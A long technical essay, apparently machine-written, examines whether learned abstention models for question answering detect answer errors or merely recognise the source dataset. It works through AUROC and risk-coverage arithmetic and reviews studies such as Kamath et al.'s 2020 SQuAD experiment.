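# Whether learned abstention models detect answer errors or only recognize the source domain

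## What an abstention model predicts, and two explanations of its success

In selective question answering, a system answers the questions it is likely to get right and abstains on the rest, so users see fewer answers but a larger share of correct ones. The idea is older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the name selective classification for any classifier with a reject option, and described its essence as trading coverage for accuracy.

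A system that can abstain has an answering model, which answers every question, and a confidence score for each answer. If the score clears a fixed threshold, the user sees the answer. Otherwise the system returns something like "I don't know". The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the answering model gives its own top answer. This baseline, called MaxProb, goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). A more complex design adds a second model, a correctness predictor, which outputs a probability that the answer is correct. A correctness predictor can do well on a test without telling right answers from wrong ones, and understanding how requires knowing the measures researchers use to evaluate it.

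### Coverage, risk and two areas that run in opposite directions

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose an answering model attempts ten questions and gets six right, and a correctness predictor scores its answers as follows.

| Rank | Score | Answer | Coverage if the system stops here | Risk if the system stops here |
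|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.91 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.88 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.74 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.69 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.55 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.42 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.15 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

With the threshold at 0.70, the system answers five questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and risk is 20%. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. One point commonly reported from this curve is coverage at 80% accuracy, the largest share of questions the system can answer with at least 80% of its answers right. Here that is 60%, because five of the top six answers are right and accuracy is below 80% if the system answers any more.

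The area under the curve is roughly the average of the risk column, 0.19 in this example. It cannot reach zero, because the answering model made four mistakes and the system must show them all at full coverage. The best possible ordering puts the six right answers first, which lowers the area to 0.11. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the general formula for this ideal. If the answering model's accuracy without abstention is *a*, the best accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* otherwise.

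AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

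Both quantities are areas under a curve, but a good predictor has a low risk-coverage area and a high AUROC. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, abbreviate the risk-coverage area as AUC, which in many other papers means AUROC. The two can also rank methods differently. The risk-coverage area depends on the answering model's accuracy as well as on the ordering, which is why Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, prefer it for judging a whole system. AUROC depends only on the ordering and always has the same chance level, so it is more useful for studying what a predictor has learned.

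### Where the training labels come from

To train a correctness predictor, a developer runs the answering model on questions with known answers, preferably questions that model did not see in training. The developer compares each output with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong. A classifier then learns to predict the label from whatever inputs the developer allows. A calibrator uses a few features, such as the length of the passage and the answering model's top probabilities. A probe uses the hidden states, which are the language model's internal activations. A question-only predictor uses only the question.

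In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA four times each, and marked each answer by exact matching against a list of accepted answers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the mark from the question and the answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the trained predictor reached an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.779 for asking the original model whether its answer was true. Averaged over two thresholds, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. All the training questions came from one dataset, so the gain cannot come from telling datasets apart, but it could still come partly from recognizing easy and hard topics within TriviaQA.

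The marks are imperfect because exact matching rejects valid answers that are missing from the answer list. When Terven and colleagues had 150 responses reviewed, 40 that the matching had marked wrong turned out to be correct. They had not drawn the sample to estimate an overall error rate, but it shows that a "wrong" label sometimes reflects a gap in the list. If one dataset's list omits more valid answers than another's, a predictor can learn that difference too.

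A mark doesn't show why an answer was wrong. Training rewards the use of any feature that correlates with the marks, and the source of a question can correlate with them very strongly.

### Error detection and domain recognition

A question's domain is its source, which in most experiments means the dataset it came from. The domain on which developers trained the answering model is the source domain, and the others are unfamiliar domains. A domain's base rate of correctness is the share of its questions that the model answers correctly, and this rate can differ greatly between domains. In the 2020 experiment of Kamath and colleagues, it was 81% on SQuAD, the source domain, and between 18% and 48% on five other datasets.

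A predictor's success on a mixture of such datasets has two possible explanations. One is error detection, where the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same domain. The other is domain recognition, where it roughly identifies a question's source and outputs something close to that domain's base rate. It then gives high scores to questions that look like SQuAD and low scores to the rest, which raises AUROC on the mixture above 0.5 even if it cannot tell right SQuAD answers from wrong ones.

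Pooling can raise the score of even a good predictor. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a detector of unsupported statements that reached an AUROC of 0.924 on the pooled output of six text generators but 0.896 when averaged generator by generator. The generators' error rates ran from 9.3% to 55.8%, and those differences helped the ranking when the outputs were pooled. The detector plainly worked within each generator's output, and pooling added a little. A real abstention model may well both detect errors and recognize the source domain. Experiments are needed to determine how much pooling adds for question answering and whether the model still beats chance without that gain.

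Crossing familiarity with correctness gives four cases, and the explanations disagree about two of them.

| | Answering model is right | Answering model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | Both answer | Error detection abstains, domain recognition answers |
| Unfamiliar question | Error detection answers, domain recognition abstains | Both abstain |

An abstention model that only recognizes the source domain will score well on a test set made up mostly of familiar questions answered correctly and unfamiliar ones answered wrongly. To test whether it detects errors, we need unfamiliar questions that the answering model gets right and familiar ones that it gets wrong.

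Research on image classifiers has already found examples of both these cells. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test photographs for a classifier that had labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly. At a moderate brightness setting it still labelled 80.4% correctly, so a monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would have rejected about four correct labels for each mistake it stopped. They also used the true labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, across 27 test sets and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, which the classifier could not label correctly, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images.

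Jaeger and colleagues make the same complaint in terms of labels. Researchers who say they want to catch a classifier's failures often test against an "outlier label", which records whether an input is unusual, when they should test against a "failure label", which records whether the classifier was wrong. Correctness predictors for question answering already train and test on the failure label. This is an improvement, but it does not show which explanation is right, because the failure label is correlated with the domain in a mixture of datasets.

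### What each explanation predicts

The cleanest test draws every question from the same dataset. A model that only recognizes the domain would score them all about the same, and its AUROC would fall to 0.5, while a model that detects errors would still rank right answers above wrong ones.

But domains have subdomains. A trivia dataset may cover both sport and chemistry, and a predictor that has learned which subjects the answering model is weak in will score above 0.5 without examining any particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) narrows the comparison to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where recognizing hard questions cannot help. Across questions, the model's hidden states early in its reasoning added little to what question difficulty already predicted, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

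Changing the answering model's accuracy within a domain can also test the two explanations. Suppose a predictor was trained on encyclopedia questions, 80% of which the answering model got right, and trivia questions, 40% of which it got right. The predictor is then tested on a new, easier trivia collection, where the answering model gets 80% right. If the predictor only recognizes the domain, its scores should stay near 0.4 and the system should refuse almost everything. If it detects errors, its scores should rise with the accuracy.

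This test is harder to interpret than the single-domain one, because a predictor can rank answers well and still misjudge how often they are right. Terven and colleagues applied their TriviaQA predictor, without adjustment, to NQ-Open, a dataset of search-engine questions. It ranked answers there with an AUROC of 0.787, well above chance. But at a threshold meant to release only answers with a better than 65% chance of being right, 46% of the released answers were wrong by exact matching. Over the two thresholds they tested, the system scored worse than one that never answered. Inaccurate probabilities in a new domain therefore don't establish that a predictor only recognizes domains, though a collapse in its ranking there would be stronger evidence of it.

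The two explanations also differ in what they predict for a predictor that is given only the question. A question's wording, length and topic often reveal its source, so domain recognition predicts that a question-only predictor will do about as well as one that is also given the answer and the answering model's probabilities. Under error detection, the question-only predictor may do worse, because it cannot distinguish right and wrong answers to the same question. A high question-only score on a mixture is consistent with domain recognition but does not prove it, because some questions are visibly harder than others in the same dataset. Here too, the relevant figure is the score within one domain.

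### Questions that nobody could answer

Abstention has another meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes abstaining because *this model* would probably err from abstaining because of the query itself, which may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) collects six kinds of the second sort of question: those with no known answer, those with a false premise, those whose answer has gone out of date, matters of opinion, those whose context lacks a needed detail, and those where the request itself lacks one. One example is a request for a dog's drug dose at 5 mg per kilogram that omits the dog's weight, so even a better model would have to abstain.

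Skill at predicting answer errors carries over poorly to identifying unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues tested their calibrator on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. It scored 54.0% at identifying them, against 48.9% for a baseline that always makes the most common choice. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a similar gap in five language models. Classifiers trained on the models' output confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67.

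Probes on the hidden states did far better at answerability, scoring 0.97 to 0.99, but a good part of that score came from the choice of benchmark. Source was again a confound, because the benchmark drew its answerable and unanswerable questions from different places, and a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. On a dataset where both kinds of question came from the same internet forum, the word-only classifier dropped to 0.59 and the probes to between 0.69 and 0.73.

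Selective question answering, as used here, excludes such questions. Every question has a reference answer, and the issue is whether the answering model will produce it.

### What each failure costs

A predictor that only recognizes domains fails in both disputed cells, with different consequences. Guérin and colleagues call it a loss of availability when a system withholds correct output and a loss of safety when it lets errors through.

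At the accuracies reported in 2020, a system that answered every SQuAD question and refused every TriviaQA question would withhold 48 correct answers per 100 TriviaQA questions and show users 19 wrong answers per 100 SQuAD questions. *I-CALM* (2026), which prompts language models to abstain selectively, treats withholding correct answers through indiscriminate abstention as the failure to avoid. This failure is also hard to notice in use, because users can't check answers they never see and can go on assuming that the model cannot handle the refused subject. The wrong SQuAD answers do reach users, but they come with high confidence scores in a subject where the system is usually right, so users have the least reason to check them.

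## How the mix of domains changes a predictor's score

Let *x* be the input that a correctness predictor sees. If questions come from several domains, the chance that the answer is correct is a weighted sum over them:

P(correct | *x*) = Σ P(*d* | *x*) × P(correct | *x*, *d*)

The sum is over the domains *d*. The first factor is the probability that an input like *x* comes from domain *d*, and the second is the probability that this answer is right, given that the input comes from *d*.

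A predictor that only recognizes domains keeps the first factor, P(*d* | *x*), and replaces the second with the domain's base rate of correct answers. If a question has a 90% chance of coming from a domain where the answering model gets 80% right, and a 10% chance of coming from one where it gets 40% right, the predictor outputs 0.76 regardless of the answer. To detect errors, a predictor must let the second factor vary among questions from the same domain. In practice, P(*d* | *x*) is often close to 1 for a single domain, because the source can usually be identified from the question.

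### The case for using the domain

Using the domain is a valid way to predict whether an answer is correct. Take two answers with true probabilities *p* and *q* of being correct. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance of the reverse is *q*(1 − *p*). The first product is larger exactly when *p* is larger than *q*, so ranking answers by P(correct | *x*) gives the highest AUROC achievable from the input. That probability depends partly on the domain, so where base rates differ, a predictor that discards the domain usually loses some accuracy.

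This is the strongest argument for domain recognition, and it holds as long as the base rates stay fixed. If a system will always receive the same kinds of questions and its answering model will never change, its developer should want the predictor to use the domain. But a base rate is specific to one answering model and one collection of questions, so it changes when the developer retrains the model or when users start asking easier questions on the same subject.

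### Two domains and 9,600 pairs

Suppose a test has 100 questions from a familiar domain, of which the answering model gets 80 right, and 100 from an unfamiliar domain, of which it gets 40 right. A score that depends only on the domain is 0.8 for every familiar question and 0.4 for every unfamiliar one. Pairing each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Does the right answer score higher? |
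|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 1/6 | Tie, counts as half |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1/4 | Tie, counts as half |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 80 × 60 = 4,800 | 1/2 | Always |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 40 × 20 = 800 | 1/12 | Never |

Same-domain pairs make up 5/12 of the total, and the score is at chance on them. Cross-domain pairs make up the other 7/12, and the score orders 6/7 of them correctly. The AUROC is therefore 5/12 × 1/2 + 7/12 × 6/7, or about 0.708.

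The same bookkeeping works for any score and any number of domains. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, set it out for groups of people instead of domains of questions:

AUROC = Σ P(*d* | right) × P(*e* | wrong) × A(*d*, *e*)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of domains, including each domain paired with itself. P(*d* | right) is the share of right answers that come from *d*, P(*e* | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that come from *e*, and A(*d*, *e*) is the chance that a right answer from *d* scores above a wrong answer from *e*. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of label bias in clinical prediction, writes the two-group case as four terms, which match the four rows of the table.

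The size of the effect depends on the gap in base rates and the proportions of the mix. The widest gap in Kamath and colleagues' 2020 experiment was between base rates of 81% and 18%. With those rates, a domain-only score reaches an AUROC of 0.815 on an equal mix. With the original rates of 80% and 40% but nine familiar questions for every unfamiliar one, it reaches only 0.60. An AUROC from a mixed test set is therefore hard to interpret without the proportions and the base rates.

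### What happens when the base rates change

If the answering model instead gets 90% of the unfamiliar questions right and the score stays the same, there are 170 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The score still correctly ranks the 800 pairs of a familiar right answer and an unfamiliar wrong one, but it reverses all 1,800 pairs of an unfamiliar right answer and a familiar wrong one. AUROC falls to 0.40, worse than random scores. If both domains have the same base rate, the two kinds of cross-domain pair are equally common and cancel out, so AUROC is 0.5.

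Within one domain, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, provided that the score distributions for right and wrong answers each stay the same. Researchers, including Kallus and Zhou, usually describe AUROC as unaffected by base rates, but this does not hold for a mixture of domains. Changing one domain's base rate changes the shares of right and wrong answers that come from each domain, and so changes the weights in the sum.

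A real predictor probably uses both the domain and the answer. Suppose a sign of quality, such as a high top probability, accompanies 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in both domains. A score based only on this sign has an AUROC of 0.70 in each domain and on any mixture of the two. A score that combines the sign with the domain, fitted to the original base rates, outputs 0.90 for familiar questions with the sign and 0.63 for those without it. For unfamiliar questions, it outputs 0.61 with the sign and 0.22 without it. The table shows the AUROC of each score on an equal mix as the base rates change.

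| What the score uses | Inside each domain | Base rates 80% and 40% | Base rates 80% and 80% | Base rates 80% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sign only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Domain and sign | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

At the original base rates, the domain-only score has a slightly higher pooled AUROC than the score that detects errors, so pooled AUROC cannot show which of them detects errors. The combined score has the highest pooled AUROC, which is consistent with the defence of domain recognition. At base rates of 80% and 90%, however, the combined score drops to chance on the mixture, even though it separates right from wrong answers within each domain as well as before. A poor pooled AUROC after a change of data is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has learned nothing about errors.

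*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes a related effect in verifiers, which are models that check another model's output. A verifier that tests one requirement without error can look worse just because the mix of failures has changed.

Checking calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, also doesn't reveal that a predictor scores answers by domain alone. At the original base rates, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right and 40% of those it scores at 0.4 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) warn in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* that a predictor that outputs little more than the base rate can have a very low calibration error and still rank answers no better than chance.

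Calibration also fails once the base rates change. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the case where every answer gets the same confidence *q* and accuracy is *a*. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is then |*a* − *q*|. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). In the unfamiliar domain, the predictor's confidence *q* stays at 0.4 while *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5 and the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.34. Yang and colleagues derived these formulas to compare language models, but the same algebra applies to domains. Between models, they found that gaps in calibration error correlated at −0.67 with gaps in accuracy.

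### An audit of 35 uncertainty scores

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) measures how much the mix of domains matters with real scores rather than invented ones like those above. It reanalyses 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks: 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, 2,000 questions about short passages from CoQA, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Each answer came with 35 uncertainty scores. Most are formulas applied to the model's output or internal states, with no training on marked answers, but the arithmetic of pooling domains is the same as for learned predictors.

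The audit examined whether the better of two scores stays better for every mix of tasks. Movahhedrad and colleagues write the difference in AUROC between the scores as a sum over pairs of tasks, like the decomposition above. If one score leads within every task, only the same-task terms are guaranteed to be in its favor. With two tasks, it stays ahead for every mix only if its deficit on cross-task pairs, suitably weighted by the base rates, is no larger than the geometric mean of its two within-task leads.

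To show how bad the cross-task terms can get, they construct a score that is four times the group number, plus one if the answer is right. In group 1, wrong answers score 4 and right ones 5; in group 2, they score 8 and 9. The score orders answers perfectly within each group, but across groups the order depends only on the group number, so a wrong answer from group 2 scores above every right answer from group 1. If half the answers in each group are right, AUROC is 1 for a single group, 0.75 for an equal mix of two and 0.67 for an equal mix of three. A rival with an AUROC of 0.708 in every group does worse than this score in each group and in every mix of two groups, but better on the equal mix of three. The constructed score is the opposite of the domain-only score, because it detects errors perfectly within each group but has an unimpressive pooled AUROC.

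The effect was milder in the real scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared all 595 pairs of scores, using about half of the data to pick the leader in each pair and the other half to check it. In 239 pairs, the leader was also ahead within all four tasks on the second half. In 66 of those pairs, some mix of the tasks reversed the order.

One such pair was the probability of the model's whole answer and a measure of how far several sampled answers contradict each other. The probability had the higher AUROC in every task, by at least 0.014, and its lead was 0.080 when all four tasks had equal weight. On a half-and-half mix of GSM8K and TriviaQA, however, its AUROC was 0.079 lower. A likely reason is that the probability of a whole answer shrinks with each added word, so a correct worked solution in mathematics can have a lower probability than a wrong two-word trivia answer.

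This explanation can be tested by putting each score on a common scale. Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced every raw value with its approximate rank among values from the same task, using the first half of the data to fit the conversion. This keeps the order within each task, so each score detects errors there as well as it did before. All 66 reversals disappeared. In 347 of the 595 pairs, the leader still depended on the mix, but that was because different scores were better on different tasks.

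This alignment forces every domain to have the same spread of scores, even if the answering model is much worse in one of them. In the two-domain example, aligning the combined score by average rank would lower its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.61 at the original base rates. Movahhedrad and colleagues acknowledge that the method can remove genuine differences in risk.

It also may not work everywhere. In a smaller run with Qwen3-1.7B, four pairs each had the same leader in every task, and one of them reversed by 0.037 on a new mix. After alignment the reversal was still 0.026, though its uncertainty interval included zero.

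Large differences in base rates do not always cause reversals either. The same audit tested four confidence scores for an image classifier on corrupted photographs, where the error rate ranged from 24.7% for slight changes in brightness to 93.0% for severe noise. It grouped the corruptions into four families and made 18 comparisons. In 15 of them, one score led in every family, and the same score still led on the held-out images under every mix of the families. All four scores were simple functions of the same classifier's outputs, which may be why they responded to the corruptions in similar ways.

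The marking is a bigger weakness in the language-model result. In the saved CoQA labels, an answer is right only if it exactly matches one stored answer, including capital letters and punctuation. By that standard, the model got 37% of CoQA right and between 54% and 57% of each other task. A looser test, which accepts answers that share enough words with the stored one, changed 676 of the 2,000 CoQA marks. An exact match also passes the looser test, so nearly all of these changes should be from wrong to right. They would raise CoQA accuracy to about 71%, making it the easiest of the four tasks instead of the hardest.

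Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore rechecked the reversals they had found on the first half of the data, keeping each mix fixed. Of 62 reversals among pairs in which one predictor led in every task, 55 held on the second half under the original marks, but only 13 held under all three ways of marking they tried. The largest reversal went from a deficit of 0.123 to a lead of 0.216 under the looser rules. The audit shows that pooling can reverse a comparison of real scores, but it is much less certain how often this happens for reasons other than faulty marking.

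### Every question as its own domain

The decomposition works at any level of detail, even when each question is treated as a domain made up of repeated answers to it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each and gets nine answers right on the first and one on the second. A predictor that scores every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0 has a pooled AUROC of 0.9, but an AUROC of 0.5 on each question separately.

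Zhou and colleagues then took hundreds of sampled responses per question from five language models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. They scored each response by its logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. In pairs of one right and one wrong response, the right one had the larger gap 58.3% of the time when both came from the same question and 80.1% of the time when they came from different questions in the same dataset.

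Pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost identical to the AUROC for different-question pairs, because those made up about 99% of all pairs. It would have been close to 0.8 even if the score had been at chance on same-question pairs. AUROC was higher for different-question pairs than for same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of five models, three datasets and four measures of certainty, and the uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

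Part of this advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which can't contribute any same-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a related pair of measures. The first is the average AUROC within a question, with every question weighted equally. The second is how well a question's average score predicts which of two questions the model answers correctly more often. For the logit gap, the first was 0.615 and the second was 0.740. On only those questions with both right and wrong responses, the second fell to 0.666, and the interval for the remaining difference between the two measures included zero.

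Much of the 0.801 AUROC seems to come from recognizing which questions are hard. None of it can come from recognizing the dataset, because both responses in each pair came from the same one. Recognizing hard questions is useful to an abstention system, which chooses among answers to different questions and can reduce errors by refusing the hard ones. But a within-domain AUROC of 0.8 does not measure how much the predictor has learned about the answers themselves.

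### Averaging within domains, and the single threshold

One can correct for pooling by computing AUROC separately in each domain and averaging the results. This removes the cross-domain pairs, so a score that depends only on the domain gets 0.5, as it should.

Ghinassi and colleagues used this average for their main results after finding that pooling changed their conclusions. They tested confidence scores on UNO-Bench, a set of questions about audio, images and combinations of the two, where accuracy on the four parts ran from about 40% to over 80%. MiniCPM-o 4.5's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.698 on the pooled questions and 0.656 averaged over the parts. For answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Semantic Volume, which measures how widely a model's repeated answers differ, had the best pooled AUROC at 0.637, compared with 0.612 for a score that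 compares the model's reasoning with the audio and images. Semantic Volume lost this lead when AUROC was averaged over the parts, with 0.602 against 0.610, though that difference is too small to show which score is better.

However, Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that averaging per-domain scores gives a different metric, suited to cases where people rank answers only within a task. An abstention system with a single threshold applies it to answers from every domain, so it also matters whether right answers in one domain score above wrong answers in another, which the average does not measure.

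Kallus and Zhou show that similar AUROCs within groups can hide a large difference across them, using data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They trained a score to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence within two years. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the score ranked them correctly only 60.4% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked them correctly 81.3% of the time. If a court used one cutoff for everyone, this difference would disadvantage Black defendants who had not reoffended.

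The combined score in the two-domain example has the same problem in an extreme form. Its average within-domain AUROC is 0.70 at every set of base rates, but with a threshold of 0.62, the system answers every familiar question and refuses every unfamiliar one. If the answering model gets 90% of the unfamiliar questions right, the system withholds 90 correct answers for every 100 unfamiliar questions, which the average AUROC does not reflect.

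A separate threshold for each domain would avoid this, but the developer would need answers marked right or wrong from every domain, and the system would have to identify the domain of each new question. Without separate thresholds, evaluators need the cross-domain figures as well as the average. The most important is the chance that a right answer from the unfamiliar domain scores higher than a wrong answer from the familiar one, which is zero for the combined score.

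## The 2020 experiment with SQuAD and five unfamiliar datasets

Kamath and colleagues studied a setting in which users ask some questions like those in the answering model's training data and some unlike them, and the developer must train a correctness predictor without knowing what the unfamiliar ones will be. On average, their calibrator let the system answer 56.06% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.23% for MaxProb. Each test mixed SQuAD with a dataset on which the model answered correctly much less often, so domain recognition could have produced some or all of that gain, and the paper and its appendix contain enough figures to estimate how much.

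### Six datasets, 20 pairings and seven features

Kamath and colleagues trained the answering model, BERT-base, on SQuAD. BERT-base is a small language model by current standards. Each SQuAD item pairs a question with a Wikipedia passage, and the model answers by selecting a stretch of text from the passage. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer.

The other five datasets came in the same format from a 2019 competition. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) describe in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* how they converted 18 datasets to this format, and they list each one's average passage length in tokens. The last column below shows the SQuAD-trained model's accuracy when it answers every question.

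| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Passages | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Paid workers who had read the passage | Wikipedia | 137 | 80.95% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Web search results | 784 | 48.43% |
| HotpotQA | Paid workers asked to combine two paragraphs | Wikipedia | 232 | 44.88% |
| Natural Questions | Google users | Wikipedia | 153 | 42.78% |
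| NewsQA | Paid workers who saw only a headline and summary | CNN articles | 599 | 40.45% |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Web search results | 749 | 17.98% |

A developer can usually foresee some unfamiliar questions but not all. To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues used two of the five unfamiliar datasets in each run, one to help train the calibrator and the other to test it. Most of their results are averages over all 20 ordered pairs of datasets. Each test set had 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the second unfamiliar dataset, with no labels to show which dataset a question came from.

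The calibrator was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It had seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the five highest probabilities from the answering model's softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the known unfamiliar dataset, with another 400 of each for tuning its settings. A second calibrator used only SQuAD questions, 3,200 for training and 800 for tuning, so the amount of data could not explain a difference between the two.

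| Confidence score | Risk-coverage area (× 100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| MaxProb, with known unfamiliar data added to the answering model's training | 19.61 | 51.75% | 22.76% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.67% | 26.68% |
| Calibrator trained on the mix | 18.47 | 56.06% | 29.42% |
| Best possible ordering of the SQuAD-trained model's answers | 9.64 | 74.92% | 66.59% |

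The mixed calibrator had a lower risk-coverage area than MaxProb in all 20 pairings. The 2,000 known unfamiliar questions also helped more when used to train the calibrator than when used to retrain the answering model. But when the extra questions came from the test dataset itself, retraining the answering model and using MaxProb did better, with an area of 16.35 against 17.87 for a calibrator.

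### Why MaxProb does badly on a mixture

The same MaxProb value corresponds to different accuracies in different domains. When the answering model gave its top answer a probability of 0.6, that answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar datasets. A single threshold therefore accepts too many answers on the unfamiliar datasets relative to the number it accepts on SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues point out that this can happen even if MaxProb ranks answers well within each domain.

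Part of the gap comes from how answers are marked. SQuAD's test questions each have several acceptable answers, but the model trains on only one, which makes MaxProb look underconfident on SQuAD. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one reference answer per question, MaxProb's probabilities matched its accuracy on SQuAD but were still too high on the unfamiliar data.

The answering model can also produce a better confidence score without any answers marked right or wrong. Kamath and colleagues ran BERT 30 times with dropout, which switched off a different random part of the network each time, and averaged the probabilities of its chosen answer. This average reached 57.49% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary calibrator, but took 30 times the computation. A calibrator that used the dropout probabilities and their variance reached 59.99% when trained on the mix of SQuAD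 and unfamiliar data, and 58.35% when trained on SQuAD alone. With these better probabilities, the unfamiliar training data added only 1.6 points.

### A classifier trained to recognize the domain

In an appendix, Kamath and colleagues tested domain recognition directly. They kept the calibrator's design, features and training questions but changed the labels, so that the classifier learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether the answer was right. They used its predicted probability of "SQuAD" as the confidence score. Coverage was 37.91% at 80% accuracy and 14.26% at 90%, both well below MaxProb's.

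Since the calibrator and the classifier differed only in their labels, this is good evidence that the calibrator learned something other than how to recognize SQuAD. But the control is weaker than it looks, because the classifier learned to tell SQuAD from one unfamiliar dataset and then had to tell it from another. Kamath and colleagues don't report how often it succeeded.

There is reason to doubt that the classifier often recognized unfamiliar domains. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an extra class for "anything else", which contained cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. A classifier trained to tell SQuAD from NewsQA could make the same mistake.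 If it relies on passage length, it will accept Natural Questions as SQuAD, because their passages differ by only 16 tokens on average. The 37.91% could mean that recognizing the domain is of little use, or that this classifier was bad at it.

The control is also easy to confuse with the method. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues, 2022) states at one point that the 2020 study helped selective prediction by training a separate model to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar domains. That model was the control, and it did worse than MaxProb. The paper's related work section correctly describes the calibrator as a predictor of the answering model's confidence.

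In a related experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues took an answering model trained on Natural Questions, calibrated it without any unfamiliar data, and tested it on mixtures with a growing share of TriviaQA questions. As the share grew, the area under the risk-coverage curve became much worse for the uncalibrated model but stayed roughly steady for the calibrated versions. This agrees with the 2020 result for the SQuAD-only calibrator, but the same two explanations remain possible because this experiment also used mixtures.

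### What perfect domain recognition would achieve

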